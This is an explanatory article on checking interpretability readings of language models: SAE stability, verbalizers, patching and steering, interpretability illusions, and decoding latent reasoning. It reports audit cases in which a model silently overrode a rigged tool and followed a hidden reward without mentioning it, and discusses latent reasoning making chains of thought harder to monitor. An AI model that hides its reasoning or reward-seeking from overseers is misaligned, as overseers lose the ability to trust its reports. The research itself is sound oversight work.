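Proposed decipherments of Linear A also disagree. Cyrus Gordon read it as a Semitic language, Leonard Palmer as a relative of Luwian, and Hubert La Marle as an early relative of Persian and Sanskrit. At most one of them can be right. Gordon and Palmer both started from the sound values of Linear B, which should have made agreement easier. One word on ritual objects reads *a-sa-sa-ra-me*. Palmer connected it with an Anatolian word for "lady", and others have taken it for the name of the Semitic goddess Asherah.

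Yet nearly everyone agrees on the meaning of *ku-ro*. It comes at the end of lists, beside a number that often equals the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". This inference doesn't depend on which language it was, and anyone can check the addition.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Researchers can repeat a reading of a model far more exactly than the Society could repeat a translation. To test a sparse autoencoder, they can train a second one on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. If features such as "medical professional" belong to the model, most of them should appear in both autoencoders.

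Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most features in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) had no match in another trained on the same data. An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activation. Using each direction in turn, they paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

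The matches can't be luck. Activations in that Pythia model have 768 numbers each, so the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. A feature that recurs is therefore good evidence of some real pattern in the activations.

Features that don't recur are harder to judge. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. These features tended to have less accurate labels, with exceptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on new passages. The feature matched to it in another run responded to stray characters inside longer words. The first SAE had found a real regularity that the second had missed, so a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence against it.

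Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing an unstable feature makes little difference, and most unstable features respond to rare details of spelling or wording. But groups of unstable features can still reflect structure that recurs across runs. Two SAEs can find the same small region of the activation space and divide it into different features, much as two surveyors can measure the same room along differently turned axes. In that case the region is a property of the model, even though the separate feature labels depend on the run.

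Agreement also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features and that longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE was more stable than the newer type they mainly studied. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can work equally well without reproducing each other's features.

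Features can match across SAEs because the SAEs started from the same random seed. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched features between SAEs trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that all of these SAEs had started from the same seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on this.

### The answer 491

Two runs of one method may share its faults, so agreement between different methods is usually more valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result.

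The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that stored answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the problem. It also indicated that the model's reply drew on both the early answer and the tool's result, but more on the early answer.

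This is better evidence than a second NLA would have given, because the graph doesn't use a verbalizer and it estimates causes as well as describing content. The model's behaviour already implied that it had got 491 from somewhere other than the tool. The two methods also indicated when it had done so, and they agreed. However, the researchers had read the descriptions first, so they knew what to look for in the graph.

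The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A feature for "ends with 91" can't confirm or refute that, so the agreement covers only the arithmetic. More generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions and SAE features agreed well, but the descriptions often made more specific claims than the features could support.

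### Do different models use similar codes?

If separately trained models represent the same things in compatible ways, those representations probably aren't accidents of one training run. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested this with embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They trained a method called vec2vec to convert one model's vectors into another's, without giving it both models' vectors for any passage. Training rewarded conversions that resembled the second model's vectors, kept similar passages close together, and returned near the original when converted back. In the best cases, the converted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vector the second model produced for the same passage.

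This is possible only if the models arrange their vectors in related ways. That is plausible for embedding models, which are built to place passages with similar meanings close together and learn from much the same text. Activations in the middle of a chat model serve a different purpose. The closest evidence for them comes from Holmov and colleagues, who used a rotation to map one model's internal descriptions of users onto another's. The rotation did better than chance but often failed to carry over the first model's belief.

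Aligning two models doesn't give researchers a reading of either one. Davis's test suggested that two Cretan scripts record the same language, but neither has been deciphered. Once researchers have a reliable reading of one model, an alignment might let them carry it over to another, but any errors would carry over too. If a direction labelled "doctor" actually responds to hospital vocabulary in the first model, it may well match a direction for hospital vocabulary in the second, which would then get the same wrong label.

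### When four readers count as one

Suppose four verbalizers all describe the activation from the potassium question as "the user is a doctor". If all four were first trained to imitate summaries written by Claude, as Anthropic's NLAs were, they may have learned the same guess from those summaries. Using summaries by different models would only partly help, because those models were also trained on text in which doctors ask about calcium gluconate.

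Suppose four verbalizers each write "doctor" 80% of the time when the model has inferred it and 20% of the time when it hasn't. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four write it is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, when the model has inferred it and 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, when it hasn't. Their agreement is then 256 times as likely if the model has inferred it, so an auditor who started with even odds could now be 99.6% sure that it has.

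Now suppose that in a fraction c of cases all four simply repeat a common guess. If that guess is as accurate as a single verbalizer, the ratio becomes:

(0.8c + 0.8⁴(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.2⁴(1 − c))

The common guess may also be a habit, so that it is "doctor" whatever the activation contains. In that case, c replaces both 0.8c and 0.2c. Here are the ratios:

| Cases with a common guess | Guess as accurate as one verbalizer | Guess is always "doctor" |
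|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 | 256 |
| 1% | 115 | 36 |
| 10% | 21 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A single verbalizer gives a ratio of 4, and if all four repeat a habit in one case in ten, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one independent reading. Adding verbalizers doesn't solve the problem. If they instead share an accurate guess in 10% of cases, agreement among ten gives a ratio of only about 9, less than half the ratio for four. Ten imperfect verbalizers rarely all agree when they read independently, so when they do all agree, they are probably repeating something they share.

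For the same reason, some disagreement can make the remaining agreement more convincing. Wilkinson thought the occasional differences between the 1857 translations were evidence of the translators' fairness. If they had copied from each other, one would probably not have written "buffaloes" where another wrote "elephants".

An auditor can also measure how often verbalizers make the same wrong guess. In the example, the auditor could give all four verbalizers activations from many similar questions in which the user is clearly a nurse. If the model represents the user as a nurse and the verbalizers' errors are independent, all four should write "doctor" for about 1 activation in 600. If all four write it for 1 in 10, their agreement on the original question is weak evidence.

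## Does altering the internal state change behaviour as the reading says it should?

Even if several independent verbalizers agree that an activation represents "the user is a doctor", the model may never use that information. To find out, researchers have to alter the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading predicts. Scholars of a dead script can't run this kind of test, because they can't change the number of tripod cauldrons on a Pylos tablet from 2 to 3 and see whether a storekeeper fetches another one.

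Interventions make a reading much easier to refute. If the model uses its representation of the user as a doctor when it answers the potassium question, removing that representation should make the answer more like one for a layperson.

### Three ways to change an activation

Suppose a model represents "doctor" along a direction v, a vector of length 1. The strength of "doctor" in an activation h is then the dot product v·h. To erase the direction, researchers subtract that part of the activation:

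h′ = h − (v·h)v

Erasing the direction v = (1, 0) from the activation h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). If the model's answer then changes, the model was probably using something along v. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in another direction, or a backup component may take over. Setting the value along v to 0 can also disrupt the model if 0 is unusual, as it may be when ordinary activations average 5 along v, so researchers often set it to the average instead.

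Patching copies a value from one run into another. Researchers run the model on prompt A, store an activation, and insert it while the model processes prompt B. If A is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and B is "The Colosseum is in", and the model now completes B with "Paris", the copied activation probably carries information about the landmark's location. They can also copy only the part along v:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

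If h_B is (3, 4), h_A is (−1, 2) and v points along the first axis, replacing h_B's component along v with h_A's gives (−1, 4). The model produced the −1 in h_A, but it may never produce −1 and 4 together.

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction and needs no second prompt:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 2, (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). Steering shows how the model behaves when someone supplies the information, but it doesn't show that the information was there before. A model that had represented nothing about the user might still start answering as if to a doctor when steered.

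### Mary and John

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied two prompts that differ only in the order of the names in the first sentence. One is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the other begins "Then, John and Mary". The correct next word is "Mary" in both. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 Small solves this task by detecting the repeated name and passing on a signal about its position in the first sentence. Later components use this signal to avoid that position and copy the other name.

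Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction in the last token's activation that carries this signal. If the direction is correct, copying its value from the John-first prompt into the Mary-first prompt should make the model avoid the first name, Mary, and answer "John". Without this change, the model answers "Mary" to both prompts, so a switch to "John" can't come from copying over the answer.

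Before it calculates probabilities, the model gives each possible next token a score, or logit. If Mary's logit is d higher than John's, the odds are eᵈ to 1 in favour of Mary. The average difference was about 3.5, which gives odds of 33 to 1, or 97% of the probability that the two names share. The patch reduced the difference by 141% on average. Applied to the average case, this gives:

d = 3.5 × (1 − 1.407) ≈ −1.4

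Mary's share falls to about 19% and John's rises to 81%. The model's answer changed to "John" in 75% of patches.

The researchers found this direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They found a second direction by calculating which change to the activation would most shift the later components' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, while two random directions would typically have about 0.03.

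### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA's descriptions using the NLA itself. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

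The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting activation from the other to get a vector Δ. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two descriptions have in common, including their confabulations. They then steered the model at the line break:

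h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer in which earlier research had located the planning. The Opus NLA may have read the wrong layer for changing the rhyme, but a poor reconstruction or a plan spread over several tokens could also explain the failure.

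A more basic weakness of the rhyme experiment is that the edited description contained the word "mouse". The vector may simply have made the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit".

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Without the code, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, so the researchers edited the descriptions at the bracket that closes the code, changing phrases like "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized". They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions and ran the procedure ten times. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than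 with a random one, and all its answers were still numbers.

This is the stronger test because the predicted answer doesn't appear in the edit. Making the model more likely to write "penalty" would not produce an odd number, so the vector has to affect the model's choice through something that connects the reward to the numbers.

Still, the model also gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so a vector that only weakened its representation of the reward, without making it represent a penalty, would have had the same effect. A random vector is a poor control for this because it would rarely affect the directions that the model uses at that token. Adding the original vector when the code rewards odd numbers would be more informative, since the model should then give more even numbers if the vector makes it represent a penalty. The behaviour also depends on details such as the size of the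 reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Each edit also tests only one claim. The descriptions in the reward experiment included the claim that the model suspected an alignment test, but changing "reward" to "penalty" does not test that claim.

### The J-lens

An NLA edit depends on the reconstructor to turn words into a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes a decoder that instead takes its vectors from the model's own calculations. The title refers to a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache discuss that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but the tests of the readings don't depend on it.

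The decoder is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A small change to an activation h slightly changes the final-layer activations at the same position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this effect for each layer and averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying an activation by the matrix J approximates what the remaining layers would do to it in an average context. The lens then applies the model's usual last step, in which a matrix W converts the final activation into a score for every token:

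lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, which rank tokens by how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce them, now or later. Each token also has its own direction in the activation, which researchers can use for interventions.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers exchanged it for "ant". If an activation contains an amount s of the spider direction v_s and an amount t of the ant direction v_t, the swap is:

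h′ = h + (t − s)v_s + (s − t)v_t

Swapping part of the activation while leaving the rest the same changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction may contain a trace of "6", in which case the swap would simply insert the answer. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

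Another test used one swap to predict several different answers. After the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when prompted for each, which a vector that only promoted one word could not achieve. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept. Swaps between number words worked least well, perhaps because the model's own representation of a small number doesn't match the lens direction for that word.

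The J-lens is designed to find directions that affect what a model writes, so swapping them changes what the model reports about itself, as expected. The spider test is better evidence because neither "spider" nor "ant" is the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation affects the answer. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each unstated middle step by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each vector into the part that the lens directions could express, which made up about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part gave the predicted answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they also held the lens directions at their original values, so that the remainder couldn't act through them, its success rate fell to 6%. A probe could therefore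 detect a concept mainly from parts of the activation that contribute little to the answer.

A model can also use a representation for some tasks but not others. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the researchers asked about it. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state, the model called the passage French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. The results were similar for all eight passages tested. The model must also represent the language in another way that it uses for writing. In the potassium example, changing "doctor" might alter the model's answer to "Who am I?" without altering the dose it recommends.

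### When a patch creates a pathway

An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted and still give a false picture of how the model works. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that simply copies a number. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as:

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. The value h₁ changes with the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero.

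Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Copying h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Copying h₂ alone changes nothing. But patching along the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), gives (3, 2, 1), and the output, 2h₂ + h₃, becomes 5. This patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, a pathway that the network never uses without the patch, so the result can wrongly suggest that this direction carries the input.

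The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2, inside a block of layer 8 called an MLP. This block first calculates 3,072 values, then compresses them to 768 and adds the result to the main activation. The compression ignores at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the choice between Mary and John, yet distributed alignment search found a direction in it that seemed to carry the name's position. Here are the effects of several patches, with Mary's share worked out from the average logit difference of 3.5:

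| What the patch copies | Mary's share of the probability | Answers that change to John |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | under 1% |
| Direction in the main activation | 19% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later components ignore | 28% | 63.1% |
| Direction inside the MLP | 87% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the compression ignores | 95% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 values inside the MLP | 98% | 0% |

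If the model really uses the direction, removing the ignored part should make no difference. Removing it makes a fairly small difference in the main activation but eliminates most of the effect inside the MLP. Copying everything inside the MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in Mary. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned.

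*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of distributed alignment search, rejects the word "illusion". It argues that directions which partly overlap with ignored dimensions are a normal result of how networks represent information. Everyone agrees that h₃ is the correct direction in the copying network, but when Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed the ignored part of it, the output reached only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction is also an illusion.

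That result depends on the vector's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the vector to about 0.45. If we restore its length to 1, as the formula for patching requires, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction then passes too. This test can't separate the two directions in a copying network this simple, because the output depends on only one combination of the three hidden values.

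Wu and colleagues also objected that a patch has failed if it changes only 4% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that patch rarely changes the answer by itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, their direction in the main activation changed the answer as predicted about 70% of the time, and their direction in the MLP did so 4% of the time. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position. The two groups agree about GPT-2 but disagree about whether the weak effect in the MLP should have counted as a success.

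Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment is harder to answer. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions that changed the facts a model stated, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it could produce only that one answer rather than have a more general effect. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on others, as Makelov and colleagues had done for Mary and John.

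### When the map does the work

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR. The score is how often the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Since the algorithm's steps rarely correspond to single numbers in an activation, researchers first convert the activation to new coordinates with a reversible map φ. They replace some of the new coordinates with those from another run, then convert back:

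h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates replaced)

Distributed alignment search restricts φ to linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, such as rotations, but the usual definition of a match doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves that task.

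The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that each produces a different activation at every layer. Every layer must be able to produce every output, and the network must have enough parts to match the algorithm's steps in order. Under these conditions, φ can act as a huge lookup table that identifies the inputs from their activations, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the patch, and returns an activation that makes the network give that answer. The agreement then comes from φ rather than from the network.

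Sutter and colleagues found this in practice when they tested Pythia models on prompts like the one about Mary and John, using an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a non-linear map, models with random weights gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, although they couldn't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

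The researchers calculated these scores on prompts they had kept out of the map's training. Testing on held-out prompts is therefore not enough to detect a map that does the computation itself, if those prompts have the same form as the training prompts.

### Controls for interventions

One remedy is to allow only linear maps and choose that restriction before seeing the results. However, a linear map will miss anything a model represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks have such representations, but that nobody had yet found one that affects the behaviour of a pretrained large language model. Researchers who use a more flexible map can compare its score on the trained model with its score on a network with random weights. The eight-layer map fails this control completely.

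A good score also doesn't show where a model represents something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every intervention even when the location is unsettled. To settle it, researchers need to assign each concept its own separate part of the network. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking in the main activation first. Every component adds its output to it, so signals from earlier components can't bypass the patch at that position, as they can when the patch is in an MLP. Researchers who find a direction inside a single component can remove the part of it that doesn't affect later layers and compare the result with patching the whole component.

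The experiment also needs controls. Adding a random vector of the same length shows whether any change of that size would have altered the answer. A vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control, since it is more likely to affect something the model uses.

To test the reading "the user is a doctor", an auditor could collect many pairs of messages that ask the same medical question, one from a doctor and one from a patient's relative, and use them to find a linear direction. The auditor would then patch the value along that direction between the two messages in new pairs on other medical subjects. Patching in the doctor's value should make the answer to a relative include more about doses and less about calling an ambulance, and patching in the relative's value should have the opposite effect on the answer to a doctor. Facts such as the normal range for potassium should stay the same.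 Patching the direction for an unrelated trait, such as the user's favourite sport, should have little effect on the answers.

If all these predictions held, the auditor would know that the model can use the information. To find out whether the model used it to answer the original potassium question, where the user never mentioned a profession, the auditor would have to erase the direction while the model processes that question and see whether the answer changed.

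## Can reasoning carried out in vectors be read?

Most of the checks so far concern what an activation represents at one moment. Hard problems take a model many steps, and current models usually write those steps as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text without a decoder, though it leaves things out and can mislead. In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors back into itself instead of writing the steps, and the answer may be the only text it produces.

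Latent reasoning is a good case for combining the earlier checks. Many studies of it use school arithmetic, so researchers know which steps to expect. They can change a number to make a new problem, compare the model with one that doesn't reason in vectors, and replace the vectors before the model answers.

### From written steps to vectors

A model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token, because each layer works on the output of the one before. To get further, it can write an intermediate result as tokens and read them back. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold nearly 33,000.

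Coconut, a design that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the token. Ordinarily a model uses its last-layer activation h to choose a token, then looks up that token's vector as its next input, e. Coconut uses the activation itself:

eₜ₊₁ = hₜ

After a fixed number of these steps, often six, the model returns to text and gives its answer. CODI, a design from 2025, first passes the activation through a small network g, so that eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ).

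Both designs learn from worked solutions. Coconut training starts with a model that writes every step, then replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time until none are left. CODI pairs a model that writes its steps with one that doesn't, and trains the second to match the first one's activation at a key token.

### Looped models and Astra

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more computation per token. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one with two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after. With 32 passes through the loop, an activation goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

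This design drew wide attention on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the article, a technique that improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that the technique was recurrent depth and that the information came from an anonymous source.

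Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, couldn't do much in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert his answer into a number of layers.

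Pachocki also told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. He co-authored Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to report changes of this kind, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Later statements from OpenAI were less reassuring. Its system card for Astra (a report on the model's tests), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. On 6 September, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He also co-wrote OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. It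 reports that better text prediction and some architecture changes help models reason without written steps, while other parts of training can give them more control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

### Decoding the steps

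The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which lists the tokens that a latent vector makes most likely. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a small Coconut model. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the problem is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top tokens at the latent steps included 30, then 40, then 70.

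The top tokens don't always spell out a solution this clearly, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that starts from the answer and works backwards through the ten likeliest tokens at each latent step, looking for the numbers that a known solution needs. They tested it on two Coconut and two CODI models with word problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. When numbers from the question also counted, the search found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. When they searched for solutions borrowed from other problems, the best of five was found only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search didn't match just any solution. When numbers from the question didn't count, the search found a complete solution for 65% of the correctly answered problems in one Coconut model but only 8% to 17% in the other three models, whose vectors mostly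 held results and not the numbers that produced them.

Another approach is to translate latent vectors into the activations a model has when it writes out its steps. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, trained a linear map to do this. The mapped vectors' cosine similarity to those activations was 0.61 higher than that of the unmapped vectors. They also decoded the vectors directly into tokens, with a top-token accuracy of 38%, and concluded that the vectors are faithful, compressed records of the reasoning. But unmapped vectors are a weak baseline, since a map that ignored its input and always returned the average activation of a written step might also beat them.

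*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes FLaRe, a model with a built-in decoder. One network learns to compress a written solution into eight vectors, and a second learns to turn the vectors back into equations without seeing the question. The main model then learns to produce such vectors for new questions, starting from random noise. In 49% of test problems, the decoded equations contained every expected intermediate result in the right order.

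The decoder's equations gave the right answer on 62.6% of problems, while the main model, using the same vectors, was right on 59.1%. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. A trained decoder can therefore make a model's reasoning look better than it was, much as a fluent verbalizer can add details that the activation lacks.

A decoder can also try to recover the question instead of the steps. In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) adjust a model until it can rebuild the question from its own latent vectors. On a 2024 mathematics competition, this raised one model's accuracy to 73.3%, from 56.7% for a latent method without the check. Vectors that only stored a copy of the question would also pass. Yuan and colleagues say the check tests whether the vectors still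 contain the problem and doesn't certify the reasoning.

### Does the model need the vectors?

Finding 30 and 40 in the vectors doesn't show that the model added them to get 70. The model may have computed 70 directly from the question, and the vectors may contain 30 and 40 only because the model was trained on solutions that included them.

One way to test latent reasoning is to stop it early and see whether the answer changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this on arithmetic and on two sets of logic puzzles that require following a chain of "every X is a Y" statements. On the puzzles, the latent models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of that reasoning. On arithmetic, the latent models needed at least some of their steps.

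Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar contrast. They trained versions of GPT-2 and compared their accuracy with and without the latent steps:

| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
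| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The control followed Coconut's training schedule, but at each latent position it received a learned token instead of the previous activation. This gave it extra positions to compute in without feeding its own activations back as inputs. Earlier researchers had seen Coconut's vectors cover several branches of a puzzle and then narrow to the right one, and had interpreted this as a search. The control showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, its latent positions matched expected intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. The patterns are real, but they don't show that a model reasons by passing vectors back into itself.

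A model may be influenced by its vectors even though it may be able to do without them. The Coconut model with mixed training stages did better on arithmetic without its vectors. Aswal and colleagues ran this model and the standard Coconut and CODI models on one question, then patched activations from that run into a run on a question with a different answer. In every model, patching all the latent positions restored the original output better than patching any other positions.

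Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, mapped how the steps influence each other. They set the vector at one step t to zero, let the model continue to a later step s, and made it answer from there. The influence of t on s is the average change in the probabilities the model gives at s while producing the correct answer:

W(t, s) = average of KL(p at s ‖ p at s after zeroing t)

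In models that write out their reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In Coconut and CODI, which reason in vectors, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to run from an early step straight to the last. A search that arranges decoded numbers into a chain may therefore impose an order that the reasoning didn't have.

### Changing one number

If a decoded step is genuine, it should change when the numbers it depends on change. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used this to check steps without knowing the solution in advance. They guessed which operation had produced the number at each latent step, changed one of the numbers it relied on, and decoded the vectors again. For example, if 30 came from 10 × 3, changing the 3 in the question to a 4 should turn the 30 into 40. They tried three changes for each step. In the small Coconut model, they found a complete, verified solution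 for 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three changes had to produce the expected result, and for 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers.

This test rules out many accidental matches, but a number that the model computes and never uses would also change with the question, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the steps they found. Ouali and colleagues tested whether a model relies on its vectors by moving them from one question to another. In one question, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model has to work out how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In a paired question, Ann is 8, so the steps give 16 and then 19. They ran the model on the second question, saved its vectors, and inserted them while the model answered the first. The answer should be 19 if the model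 relies on the vectors and 21 if it relies on the question.

The test used 824 pairs of questions. A model given the second question's written steps followed them 97% of the time. FLaRe's answer followed the inserted vectors in 37% of pairs, CODI's in 32% and Coconut's in 7%. Many failures occurred because the inserted vectors were wrong. On pairs where the model could answer both questions unaided, the rates were 76% for FLaRe, 68% for CODI and 19% for Coconut.

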